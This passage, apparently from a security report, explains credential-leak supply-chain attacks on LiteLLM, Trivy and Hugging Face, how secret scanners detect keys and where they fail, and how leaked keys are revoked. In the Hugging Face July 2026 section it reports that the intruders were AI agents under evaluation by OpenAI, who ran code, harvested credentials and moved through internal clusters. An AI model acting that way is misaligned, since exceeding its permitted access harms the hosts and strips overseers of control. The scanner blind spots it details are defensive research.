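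LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine. It also received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is already longer than 40 minutes.

### Confirmed victims and estimates of exposure

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two LiteLLM versions. It estimated that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version automatically. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image pins the packages it installs.

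Download counts do not show how many organisations lost credentials, since one build system can download the same package many times a day. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* estimates that thousands of organisations had build credentials exposed through Trivy. This estimate covers all organisations at risk, whether or not attackers used their credentials. When Trend Micro published its analysis, nobody had publicly confirmed that the attackers had used credentials stolen through LiteLLM.

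Far fewer projects have confirmed that attackers altered their software. The table lists the main cases after Trivy, based on reports from Trend Micro and PyPI and on JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*.

| Date in 2026 | Project | What the attackers altered | Reported route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | JavaScript packages from one publisher, EmilGroup | 28 packages in under a minute | Publishing tokens stolen from build jobs |
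| 23 March | KICS, a scanner from the company Checkmarx | All 35 tags of its GitHub action | Its build ran an altered Trivy |
| 24 March | LiteLLM | Two releases on PyPI | Publishing token exposed through Trivy |
| 27 March | Telnyx, a library for telephone services | Two releases on PyPI | Publishing token exposed through Trivy |

Datadog Security Labs advises anyone whose machine or build job installed one of the altered LiteLLM or Telnyx versions to assume, even without confirmation, that the attackers obtained every credential on it.

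### LiteLLM's second break-in

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with separate environments and short-lived credentials. In October, attackers made the new process publish a malicious release.

The attack began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM committed a settings file to a public repository. The file contained the master key for an experimental tool that ran AI coding agents. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key, according to Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026).

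On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token in it. The tool only needed permission to propose code changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. The token came from a login that had already passed a two-step check, so GitHub did not require another check before sensitive operations.

The attacker then added build jobs to internal repositories to extract the secrets available there, and obtained two engineers' GitHub tokens. Strict approval rules blocked an attempt to quietly change the release process, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn the rules off.

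A release normally required approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Wang acknowledges that the owner's token could have removed the original rule anyway.

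LiteLLM's own system built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October. An owner could change what the system built, so the attacker did not need to steal a publishing credential. Anyone who checked the signature would presumably have accepted the release.

PyPI hosted the LiteLLM release for less than two hours, but this time there is evidence that the attacker used stolen credentials. Wiz found that people had downloaded the package about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing users' AWS credentials to see which AI models those credentials could access.

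### The Hugging Face incidents of 2024 and 2026

Hugging Face stores secrets for developers whose applications it hosts, so a break-in there can expose many people's credentials at once. In 2024 the company detected unauthorised access to the system that runs these applications and said the intruder might have obtained some of the secrets. The intruder could therefore have stolen keys even from developers who had followed the company's advice to keep keys out of their code.

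SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack* reports that the company revoked the Hugging Face tokens among the affected secrets and notified their owners. It also removed organisation-wide tokens, which made actions easier to trace, and added a key management service to protect stored secrets. The company made fine-grained tokens the default. It planned to phase out the older read and write tokens "in the near future", but still offered them in 2026.

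The break-in of July 2026 started on the servers that process datasets. These servers handle files from strangers, and one of them ran code from a malicious dataset. The intruders gained control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. They also used access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating at the time.

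Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or software, but the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. When the company announced the incident on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data.

Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing and rebuilt the affected machines. It revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had reached, then began replacing others as a precaution. It used a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and identify the affected credentials. The company tightened the rules for what its clusters would run and changed its alerts so that a serious warning would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. It also advised users to replace their own access tokens.

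### What would have stopped the spread

In each case, a job, tool or server had more access than its task required, or many credentials were stored in one place. The table shows which credentials mattered most and how narrower access could have limited the damage.

| Case | Credentials that extended the break-in | Narrower permission or separation |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy, March 2026 | Automation token that could change releases | Separate tokens for routine automation and releases |
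| LiteLLM, March 2026 | PyPI publishing token | No publishing credentials in the scanning job or on developers' computers |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Organisation owner's GitHub token | A token that could only propose changes to selected repositories |
| Hugging Face, 2024 | Application developers' stored secrets | Secrets limited to what each application needed |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Cloud and cluster credentials on a processing machine | Processing machines with no credentials for other clusters |

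Narrower permissions would most clearly have limited the October attack on LiteLLM. The attacker would still have entered the agent tool with the leaked master key, but a token that could only propose changes would not have let them turn off the approval rules or extract other engineers' tokens. The March case is less certain, because nobody has established where the attackers obtained the publishing token.

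The disclosure of Hugging Face's July incident does not specify what each stolen credential permitted. If the processing machines had lacked access to other clusters, the intruder probably could not have reached those clusters without finding another route. In the 2024 case, narrower secrets would have reduced the harm to developers but would not have kept the intruder out of the store.

Separation seems to have protected Aqua's commercial scanner. The scanner shares no repositories, build systems, secrets or signing systems with the public Trivy project, and Aqua found no sign that the attackers had reached it. Aqua also waits before adopting new Trivy code and reviews it first. Since the team removed the altered version within hours, the delay may have helped as much as the separation.

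Pinning trivy-action to a specific commit would have protected projects from the moved tags. Running build steps in separate environments helps even when the chosen version is malicious. After March, LiteLLM planned to isolate its tests, security scans and publishing from one another, so that a malicious scanner could not read publishing credentials.

The speech lab could make a similar change by splitting its build job in two. The first job would install the 140 packages, then test and scan the recogniser, all without access to the hub token. The second would have the token and run only the hub's own upload program to upload the finished files. A malicious package in the first job could still alter the model before the upload, but it could not steal the token and use it to change the lab's other models.

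The training job is harder to split because its packages need to read the recordings. If the job has only the storage access it needs and no keys for other services, a malicious package could still copy the recordings, but it could not delete them or use the lab's hub account.

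## How secret scanners work and what they miss

The speech lab could look for leaked keys itself by running a secret scanner over its files before each release. A scanner can miss a real key at any of its steps, which are turning the files into text, picking out strings that might be secrets, discarding the unlikely ones and, in some cases, checking with the provider whether the rest work.

### Unpacking files and history

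A scanner has to read every commit in a git repository, because a deleted key is still in earlier commits. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning*, GitHub's scanner reads the full history of every branch. It also reads issues, discussions, pull requests (proposed changes) and secret gists (which GitHub does not list publicly). GitHub periodically rescans repositories when it adds new types of secret.

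Compression hides keys from a program that reads a file as plain text. Many datasets use Parquet, a column-based table format that is usually compressed. Ayrey's team converted Parquet files to text before scanning them, which suggests that TruffleHog could not read them directly. TruffleHog does open about two dozen kinds of compressed file, according to Truffle Security's *Secret scanning encoded and archived data*. It also decodes Base64, which Kubernetes settings files use for secrets, but not Base32, a similar encoding, unless someone adds the code.

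Before a July 2026 release, TruffleHog could skip secrets in files with lines longer than 64 kilobytes, according to Truffle Security (2026). Many text datasets put one record on each line, and a record that holds a whole web page or source file can easily exceed that length.

A scanner has to open every layer of a container image to find deleted files. TruffleHog can scan images as well as storage at Amazon and Google, and its July release added Hugging Face's storage buckets. A scan of those buckets covers only the current version of each file. If a lab overwrites a file that contains a key, the next scan won't find the key, even if a stranger has already copied it.

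### Matching known formats

Many providers give their keys a recognisable format. Hugging Face tokens begin with "hf_", and the identifier of a long-term AWS key begins with "AKIA", followed by 16 capital letters and digits. A scanner detects each format with a regular expression, a pattern that specifies which characters may appear and how many. The scanner TruffleHog has more than 700 detectors for different types of credential.

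These patterns often also specify which characters may appear next to the key. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) tested how much this matters by generating fake keys from a scanner's own patterns, placing them in settings files, web addresses, lists and other contexts, and recording whether each scanner still detected them.

Gitleaks, a popular open-source scanner, failed when certain characters followed the key. It accepted quotation marks, spaces, semicolons and the end of a line, but rejected eight of the sixteen characters tested:

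- comma
- closing parenthesis, square bracket and curly bracket
- ampersand
- forward slash
- angle bracket
- question mark

Mishra traced the problem to a short list of permitted characters in Gitleaks' settings. The problem affected six of the nine credential types that Gitleaks detected, including AWS and Google Cloud keys but not GitHub tokens. Keys in program code are usually in quotation marks, which Gitleaks accepts, so the defect probably matters most for logs and web addresses, where an ampersand often separates a key from the next value.

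Mishra's own scanner had a different fault, which was that some of its patterns failed when a key ended in a hyphen. The scanner misses one in 64 keys for SendGrid, an email service, if the last character is equally likely to be any of the 64 permitted characters. Developers rarely notice such faults because they tend to test a new pattern on one or two keys that are in quotation marks and end in a letter or digit.

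Neighbouring characters did not cause problems for TruffleHog, but the other contents of the file affected its results. It detected 66.7% of credentials when each was alone in a file and 82.8% when they were in realistic settings files. Part of the difference comes from AWS credentials, which consist of an identifier and a secret. TruffleHog reported none of the identifiers on their own but all of them when the matching secret was present. A test that uses only isolated keys will therefore underestimate how well TruffleHog detects credentials in realistic files.

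These results do not show which scanner is best. Mishra compared them on ten types of credential, and each scanner detected either every example of a type or none, so the test effectively had ten observations. The comparison was run with live testing turned off, and the versions tested, Gitleaks 8.21.2 and TruffleHog 3.82.13, appear to date from late 2024. The ranking by false alarms also depended on the test files. Mishra's scanner raised 17 false alarms on artificial examples, where the other two raised none, but it raised the fewest of the three on 292,527 lines of real code.

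### Measuring randomness

Some secrets, such as database passwords, have no fixed format. To find them, scanners look for strings that seem random, usually by calculating their Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

The sum runs over the different characters in the string, and p(c) is the proportion of the string that is character c. The result is in bits per character. *Rare Not Random*, a post by Gitleaks creator Zach Rice, compares "aaaaaa111111" with "xA9fP2qL0sRw". The first string is half "a" and half "1", so its entropy is 1. The second has twelve different characters, so its entropy is log₂ 12, or about 3.58. Gitleaks uses a cutoff of 3.5 for secrets without a known format, so only the second string is above it.

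Short passwords cannot reach this cutoff. Even if all the characters in an 11-character password are different, its entropy is only log₂ 11, or about 3.46.

Secret scanners can easily mistake file hashes for keys, and model repositories contain many hashes. A model split into thirty large files has thirty hashes in its git pointers, and scripts that pin a revision contain commit identifiers. Like some real keys, these strings are hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) in no apparent order.

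| String | Length in hexadecimal digits | Typical entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a large file | 64 | About 3.8 |
| Git commit identifier | 40 | About 3.7 |
| GitHub token issued before April 2021 | 40 | About 3.7 |

Neither a pattern nor an entropy score can tell the last two apart. *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran TruffleHog on backups of repositories from GitHub, GitLab and Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site. TruffleHog's rules for GitHub and GitLab tokens produced 72.4% of its findings, and many of these were commit identifiers or default settings.

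Rice proposed replacing entropy with a measure based on how language models split text into pieces. Common words form a single piece, while unusual strings break into many. The word "password" is one piece of eight characters, whereas a made-up GitHub token of 24 characters breaks into 22 pieces, or about 1.1 characters per piece. Rice treated strings with fewer than 2.5 characters per piece as likely secrets.

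Rice compared the two measures on CredData, a collection of labelled strings from real repositories. Precision is the share of flagged strings that are secrets, and recall is the share of secrets that the method flags.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 21.1% | 70.4% |
| Characters per piece | 57.3% | 98.6% |
| Entropy, ignoring strings that contain several words | 76.6% | 67.1% |
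| Characters per piece, ignoring strings that contain several words | 80.4% | 95.8% |

Rice chose the 2.5 cutoff after looking at the same data, so the advantage may be smaller on new code. The method also misses passwords made of ordinary words, such as "password123", and probably does little to distinguish hashes from real secrets. One of Rice's examples of a real secret is a 15-digit hexadecimal string with about 1.5 characters per piece, and a file hash would presumably score much the same.

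Rice has since built the measure into Betterleaks, released in March 2026 as a successor to Gitleaks. Help Net Security's *Betterleaks* reports that Rice started the project after losing full control of the Gitleaks repository and name.

### Surrounding text and duplicates

The text around a string often shows what the string is. A 64-digit string after "sha256:" is almost certainly a hash, while the same string after "api_key =" probably is not. Words such as "username:password" in a database address suggest that the address is only an example.

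Wang and colleagues also look at how the rest of the project uses a string. A private key that a payment program loads from a file is more likely to be real than one that appears only in a tutorial. But this evidence can mislead, because a developer may use a real key in a file named "example".

A scanner can group identical strings before reporting its findings, as Ayrey's team did by comparing hashes of the secrets. It can then check each key with the provider once instead of thousands of times. The scanner still needs to record where each string appears so that anyone who wants to clean the files can find every copy.

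### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the lab's scanner examines 1,000,000 candidate strings, of which 100 are secrets. It finds 95% of the secrets and wrongly flags 1% of the other strings.

True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Precision: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Only about one alarm in 106 is real, although the scanner classifies 99% of the strings correctly. Nearly all the alarms come from the 999,900 harmless strings, so finding the five secrets it missed would hardly change its precision. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 9%.

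In a study by Wang and colleagues, reviewers checked a random sample of 2,000 findings from the TruffleHog scan and judged fewer than 3.4% to be genuine. Most of the others were default values, placeholders, debugging information or repeated strings. Placeholders would have failed a live test, so the sample evidently included findings that no provider had confirmed.

The number of false alarms varies between projects. In ten popular repositories, Wang and colleagues counted 635 false alarms from Gitleaks and 370 from TruffleHog. Kubernetes accounted for 306 of the Gitleaks false alarms and 142 of the TruffleHog ones, while Hugging Face's Transformers library accounted for 13 and 5.

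Someone who has dismissed many false alarms may dismiss a real one without looking closely. This is one possible reason Microsoft missed the alert about its exposed storage link.

### Testing whether a secret works

The surest way to reduce false alarms is to send each candidate secret to its provider. GitHub's *About validity checks* explains that GitHub usually sends a read-only request, and chooses one that returns no personal data. GitHub then labels the secret active, inactive or unknown.

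Suppose the lab tests all 10,094 alarms from the example above. The results might be as follows.

| Result | Real secrets | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider accepts it | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Provider rejects it | 20 | 9,500 | 9,520 |
| No answer | 15 | 499 | 514 |

The lab now has 60 alarms that it should act on immediately. But if it ignores the rest, it will overlook 15 secrets that may also work. One might be the password for a database on the university's private network, which the scanner cannot reach from outside. Another might be a key for a service the lab runs itself, at an address the file doesn't give. Even a check with a well-known provider may fail because of a network fault.

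The 20 rejected secrets had expired, or their owners had revoked them, but the test can't show whether anyone used them before that. Some providers also let owners restrict a key to certain IP addresses, so a test from elsewhere may fail even though the key works from the lab's machines.

Checking that a key is accepted doesn't show what it permits. GitHub can add details about the key's owner and scope, but only if the provider supplies them. Results also go out of date. Of 6,802 MongoDB logins in the Hugging Face scan, 6,121 still connected when Ayrey's team measured the databases.

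When a secret is in an organisation's own format, GitHub has no provider to ask whether it is still active. Since April 2026, the organisation's staff have been able to record this through GitHub's API, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* (2026).

### Testing a stranger's key

The lab may test its own keys freely, but testing someone else's means logging in to their account without permission, even if only to check whose account it is. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 can apply to anyone who makes a computer perform any function to gain access they know is unauthorised. American law also prohibits unauthorised access, although the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind other countries or prevent a private lawsuit.

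Researchers differ in how far they go in testing the secrets they find. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues did not test any of the secrets in their data, for legal and ethical reasons (*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, 2025). Ayrey's team tested keys and used the working ones to measure databases and storage buckets, but did not list the files in the buckets or change anything.

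A test that only identifies the key's owner is easier to justify, because no one can warn the owner about a working key without knowing whose it is. Measuring a database gives some idea of the danger but goes further into the owner's systems. To find out whether it holds medical records, a tester would have to read some of them, which would itself breach privacy. Even the mildest test can leave an entry in the owner's logs that looks like a thief's first attempt.

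The company that issued a key can check it without logging in as the owner. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026), when GitHub finds certain providers' secrets in a public repository, it forwards them to the provider. Hugging Face lets anyone who finds one of its tokens submit it for revocation. It gives the same response whether or not the token was valid, so the finder learns nothing about the account. The owner receives an email, but any program that depends on the token stops working immediately.

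### Where four scanners run and whether they block

The lab can run TruffleHog or Gitleaks itself, while GitHub and Hugging Face scan files on their own servers.

| Scanner | Where it runs | What it reads | What it does about a secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruffleHog | User's computer or a build job | Git history, folders, container images, cloud storage, Hugging Face repositories and buckets | Reports it; can make a build job fail |
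| Gitleaks | User's computer or a build job | Git history and folders | Reports it; can stop a commit or build job if the user sets this up |
| GitHub secret scanning | GitHub's servers | Git history, issues, pull requests, discussions and secret gists | Alerts the owner; blocks uploads that contain certain types |
| Hugging Face's scan | Hugging Face's servers | New and changed files in each upload | Emails the author if the secret works; does not block |

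TruffleHog can fail a build job when it finds a working credential. This can stop a release, but the key is already in the repository by then, and if the repository is public, a stranger may have copied it. As the Trivy attack showed, the lab should run the scanner in a job that has no credentials for publishing. Gitleaks does not check with providers whether the secrets it finds work, but Betterleaks can, according to Aikido Security, which employs Rice.

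Hugging Face runs TruffleHog on every push, git's term for uploading commits to a server. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* says the site emails the author only about secrets that a provider has confirmed, and authors can turn these emails off. It also warns that an unconfirmed secret may still be harmful. In the lab's example, the 15 secrets that got no answer would not trigger an email. Because the scan does not block the push, even a confirmed key remains public until someone acts. This partly explains why researchers keep finding working tokens on the site.

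GitHub's push protection rejects a push if it contains certain types of secret. It runs on public repositories without charge, and in August 2026 GitHub added keys for Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, to the types it blocks by default. GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope* lists several reasons why a secret may still get through:

- Push protection covers only the most recognisable types of secret, which cause the fewest false alarms.
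- It recognises recently created Azure storage keys but not those in older formats.
- GitHub detects an AWS credential only if both its parts are in the same file.
- The check may time out on a very large push, and it skips any push to a public repository that exceeds 50 megabytes.

A research team could easily exceed the 50-megabyte limit. The lab's first push probably will if it includes an hour of uncompressed sample recordings. GitHub's ordinary scan may later find a key in that push, but the key will already be public.

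Fixing a blocked push can require rewriting commit history. Suppose a researcher adds a key in the first of five commits, deletes it in the third and pushes all five. GitHub rejects the push because the first two commits still contain the key. The researcher has to rewrite the first commit, which changes the identifiers of the four that follow. GitGuardian's *GitHub push protection enhancing open source security with limitations to consider* recommends scanning before each commit, so that the key never enters the history. GitGuardian sells a tool that does this, but the argument is sound, and Gitleaks can do the same for free.

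Companies can use GitHub's public monitoring service to find leaks in employees' personal repositories. The service searches public repositories for secrets linked to members of the company's GitHub organisation or to email addresses at the company's domains. It could miss secrets leaked by a contractor who uses a personal email address and does not belong to the organisation.

### Language-model classifiers

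A language model can read the code around a candidate string and judge whether the string is a secret. Rahman and colleagues trained several small open models to do this using SecretBench, a collection of 97,479 strings that 761 regular expressions had picked out from 818 GitHub repositories. People had labelled 15,084 of the strings as secrets. The models received each candidate string with 200 characters of surrounding code.

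The best model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, achieved an F1 score of 0.985. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in a single figure:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The test used 1,500 secrets and 1,500 other strings. The model missed 37 of the secrets and wrongly flagged four of the other strings, a false-positive rate of about 0.27%. GPT-4o, which received a few examples but no special training, scored 0.939 on the same test.

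Half the strings in the test were secrets, a much higher proportion than in most repositories. If the model's error rates stayed the same, its precision would depend on the proportion of secrets among the candidates it received.

| Proportion of candidates that are secrets | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 99.7% |
| 15.5%, as in SecretBench | 98.5% |
| 3.4%, the upper limit that Wang and colleagues found for TruffleHog's findings | 93% |
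| 0.01%, as in the lab's example | 3.5% |

The model could therefore be useful for checking another scanner's findings, but would raise mostly false alarms if it judged every candidate string in the lab's files. Its precision in that second use is also very uncertain, because the false-positive rate is estimated from only four mistakes. The test is consistent with a true rate from 0.1% to 0.7%, which would put the precision between about 1% and 9%.

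The error rates might also be higher in a new repository, because the training and test examples came from the same 818 repositories and the model may have learned patterns specific to those projects. A repository of AI models with hundreds of file hashes would be a harder test. The model also cannot find secrets that the regular expressions missed, since it never receives them.

Speed is another reason to use a language model late in the process. The model took an average of 0.19 seconds per string on a single graphics card, so a million strings would take about 53 hours. Rice's script calculated the entropy of a string in less than five millionths of a second.

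Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o tools for checking formats, reading nearby text and finding where a project uses a key. Their system was right about 94.86% of the time on 97 examples, 57 of them real leaks, and the whole test cost $2.21. A small lab could afford that, but the sample is too small and has too high a share of real leaks to show how many false alarms the lab would get. GitHub also uses AI to look for secrets without a known format. According to GitHub's *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (2026), it lists these results separately from its default alerts, so a team can deal with the more recognisable secrets first.

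## Why leaked credentials stay valid and how they are revoked

Finding a leaked key does not stop it from working. In May 2026, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had put administrator keys for three of the agency's AWS accounts in a public GitHub repository. GitGuardian had found the six-month-old repository, but the contractor did not respond, so one of GitGuardian's researchers contacted the news site. The GitHub account went offline soon after CISA learned of the leak, but the AWS keys worked for another 48 hours.

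### Why deleting the file is not enough

Deleting a leaked token from a script leaves it in earlier commits. To remove it from those too, the speech lab might rewrite the repository's history and force-push the result, which replaces the version on the server. Forks, downloaded copies and datasets would still contain the token, and rewriting can break scripts that pin an earlier commit, so it makes sense only as cleanup after revoking the token.

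A file can also become public again after its owner restricts access to it. For *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025) searched misconfigured cloud storage for working secrets and warned the owners. One government body had exposed AWS credentials that gave access to 230 storage buckets. It restricted access to the file the day after the warning, but six days later the file was public again, probably because an automated system had redeployed it with the wrong permissions. After a second warning, the government body restricted the file again but left the credentials working.

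### How long leaked secrets remain valid

GitGuardian retests secrets that worked when it first found them on public GitHub. Of those found in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% a year later. The share still valid is 66% for secrets found in 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

Assuming owners behaved similarly each year, they revoke nearly a quarter of leaked secrets fairly soon and only about 13 percentage points more over the next three years. A key that is still valid after the first few months will therefore probably stay valid for years. The figures cover only secrets GitGuardian can test, and many of those still valid may belong to abandoned projects.

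In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) examined about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services. Based on older copies of the pages, the credentials had been public for an average of 12 months. This average is biased upward because a single snapshot is more likely to catch long exposures than short ones, and downward because it excludes any time the credentials stayed public after the snapshot.

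### Failures to detect, notify and act

A leaked key may keep working because nobody has found it, because the finder cannot reach its owner, or because the owner has received a warning and done nothing.

A team can scan all its source code and still miss a leaked key. The source code may contain only the name of an environment variable, which a build program replaces with the key itself when it assembles the files, called bundles, that the browser loads. In the website study, 62% of the credentials exposed in JavaScript were in bundles. Of the 53 site owners who acknowledged a warning from Demir and colleagues, 39 had not known about the leak.

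It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a scanner missed a leaked token or the developer ignored a warning about it. *Your Space is My Zone* found 2,934 different tokens in the source code of Hugging Face applications and concluded that the site's scanner had missed many of them. But the researchers could not see which developers Hugging Face had emailed, so the scanner may have detected some of the tokens they counted as missed.

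Notification fails when a warning doesn't arrive or reaches someone who can't revoke the key. Demir and colleagues sent 9,746 emails, and 58% bounced. That rate exaggerates the problem because they tried several standard addresses for each site, such as security@ and abuse@. At least one email reached 68.5% of the sites. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million automatic warnings to commit authors in 2025, but an author who has since left the company may be unable to revoke the leaked key.

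The two studies that followed up their warnings had similar results.

| | El Yadmani and colleagues | Demir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the secrets were | Cloud storage | Websites |
| Owners the researchers could contact | 160 of 215 leaks (74%) | 1,729 of 2,435 sites and outside suppliers (71%) |
| Owners removed or restricted the exposed copy | 62 of 160 (39%) | About half of exposures within 14 days |
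| Owners revoked the secret | 70 of 160 (44%) within five months | 26% within 14 days, 44% within 172 days |

El Yadmani and colleagues searched for the right person at each organisation by hand, while the website study relied mainly on standard addresses, yet both ended with 44% of the secrets revoked. Neither study had a comparison group of owners who received no warning. Some owners would have revoked their keys anyway, so the warnings probably prompted owners to revoke somewhat less than 44% of the secrets.

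Of the 160 owners in the storage study, 65 took no action and another 25 restricted access to the file but left the secret valid. According to GitGuardian, replacing a key is rarely a single step because teams copy keys into build systems, container images and other companies' tools. They leave a leaked key alone because they do not know what revoking it would break.

Other owners believe the key is harmless. One told Demir and colleagues that its public AWS key could only add records to a single data stream, and that it had accepted the risk of junk data. That may be reasonable, but owners are often wrong about what a key permits. A developer whose radio-transmitter firmware is used in drones and toys around the world said its leaked GitHub credentials could only read public code, but when it checked, it found that they had full access.

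### What to do about a leaked key

Suppose GitGuardian emails the lab to say that a hub write token is in a public notebook. The lab should take these steps in order:

1. Identify the token's owner and reach. The owner's settings page shows what the token permits. The lab should write this down before deleting the token, because it determines which logs to check. Tracing every further credential the token could have led to can wait.
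2. Revoke the token, or replace it first if an interruption would do more harm than the leak.
3. Update the programs that used it, giving each its own new token.
4. Check the logs for use since the day the token leaked, which may be long before the warning. SailPoint's *Hugging Face Access Token* recommends looking for unauthorised model uploads. If the token opened a file that contained other credentials, the lab has to repeat the process for each of them.
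5. Confirm that the old token fails. Hugging Face suggests running TruffleHog again to see whether the secret now comes up as "unverified". Since a failed check can produce the same label, the lab should also send one request with the old token and make sure that the hub rejects it.

The lab should revoke the hub token at once. Uploads will then fail until someone creates a new token, but people can still download the lab's public models.

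The storage account key is harder to replace because a training job received it at startup and has to be restarted to use a new one. If the lab regenerates the key immediately, links signed with the old key stop working, the job can no longer save its work, and the lab loses up to an hour of training since the last checkpoint. Waiting for the next checkpoint avoids almost all of that loss but gives a thief up to another hour to delete four terabytes of recordings. Unless the lab has a separate backup, losing an hour of rented machine time is better than losing the recordings.

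Replacing a leaked key before revoking it is better when an outage could hurt someone and the key gives little access. A hospital that transcribes emergency calls with a leaked, read-only key might spend twenty minutes switching to a new key before revoking the old one. Azure makes this easier by giving each account two keys, so programs can switch to the second before the owner regenerates the first.

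The delay is risky because strangers use the credentials they find. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers put login instructions for a server into open storage buckets. In eight cases, someone followed the instructions exactly and tried to log in. Replacing keys one at a time is even riskier when a thief may have several, as Aqua's incomplete rotation showed.

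### Who can revoke a credential

The owner is not always the only person who can revoke a token. Hugging Face offers four other routes.

| Who acts | What they need | Where the token stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Access to their own account | Everywhere |
| Organisation's administrator, by denying it | A Team or Enterprise plan | In that organisation, until an administrator approves it |
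| Organisation's administrator, by revoking it | An Enterprise plan | In that organisation, permanently |
| Anyone who finds the token | A copy of the token | Everywhere |
| Hugging Face, automatically | The token appears in an Enterprise organisation's public repository or bucket | Ayrey reports automatic revocation without specifying its extent |

The difference between fully revoking a token and cutting it off from one organisation matters when its owner belongs to several. If a researcher belongs to both a lab's organisation and a university's, the lab's administrator can revoke a leaked token's access to the lab's resources, but according to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, the token continues to work elsewhere. A thief could still use it to alter the university's models. The administrator does not need a copy of the token to revoke its access to the lab, which helps if the lab notices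 suspicious activity but does not know where the token leaked.

GitHub similarly distinguishes between removing a credential's authorisation for an organisation and deleting the credential. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announced that administrators could do either for one type of credential at a time. For accounts that their company manages, administrators can delete all of a person's access tokens without affecting that person's SSH keys.

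The administrator or anyone else who has the token can disable it everywhere by sending it to Hugging Face's revocation endpoint, a web address that accepts reports of leaked tokens. The sender needs no account and can submit several tokens at once. Sending the same token again has no effect.

The endpoint replies "202 Accepted" to every report, so nobody can use it to check whether a token exists. This protection is modest, since a thief can test a token by trying to use it. An honest finder also gets no confirmation that the report worked.

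GitHub has a comparable endpoint, which it extended in March to cover tokens issued to outside applications (GitHub, 2026). GitHub records the revocation in the owner's security log and sends an email. Neither company can restore a token revoked this way, so the owner has to create a new one.

### Automatic revocation, outages and mistaken reports

Automatic revocation removes the delay between a warning and a response. In the storage study, owners had taken some action on only about a third of the reported leaks by the day after the warning, and they took 20 days or more to act on another 17.5%. But a provider usually cannot tell what depends on the token it revokes, which could be an unused notebook or a service with thousands of users.

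A mistaken report does harm only if the string is a real token, because otherwise there is nothing to revoke. A company's scanner might find a working token in a private repository and submit it to a public endpoint, stopping a service even though no outsider had seen the token. Revoking the AWS key for the data stream would also stop a service that the key's owner had knowingly chosen to run despite the risk.

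Someone could also report a token maliciously to cause an outage, but they would need a copy of it. They could already do more damage than that with a write token, though an outage may be the most damage they could do with a read-only one.

Automatic revocation is easiest to justify when a provider recognises its own token in a public place. Anyone may already have copied the token, so leaving it active keeps the owner's service running but exposes everything else the token can access. Automatic revocation is harder to justify for private repositories, where an administrator has time to ask what would break. Providers could reduce the harm from mistaken revocations by suspending a token first and letting the owner restore it after a check, although a careless owner could then reactivate a leaked token.

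Hugging Face's automatic revocation covers only Enterprise organisations and the company's own tokens, so an AWS key in the same file as a Hugging Face token continues to work. Ayrey says the 787 live Hugging Face tokens in the 2026 scan were not covered because they came from accounts without an Enterprise plan or were in material scraped from elsewhere.

### Reporting hundreds of thousands of keys

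Warning owners individually is impractical at the scale of Ayrey's scan, which found 221,303 live secrets. If finding a contact and writing an email took ten minutes per secret, the work would take about 37,000 hours, or roughly 20 years for one full-time employee. If the researchers then reached 71% of the owners and 44% of those revoked their keys, as in the website study, about 69,000 secrets would stop working and more than 150,000 would still work. The real result would probably be worse, because a key in a dataset may come with no clue to its owner, such as the domain name that identifies a website.

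Truffle Security therefore warned the owners and providers of the most dangerous keys first, then asked providers to revoke others in bulk. A provider can match a key to a customer without searching for an email address, and can invalidate thousands of keys with one program.

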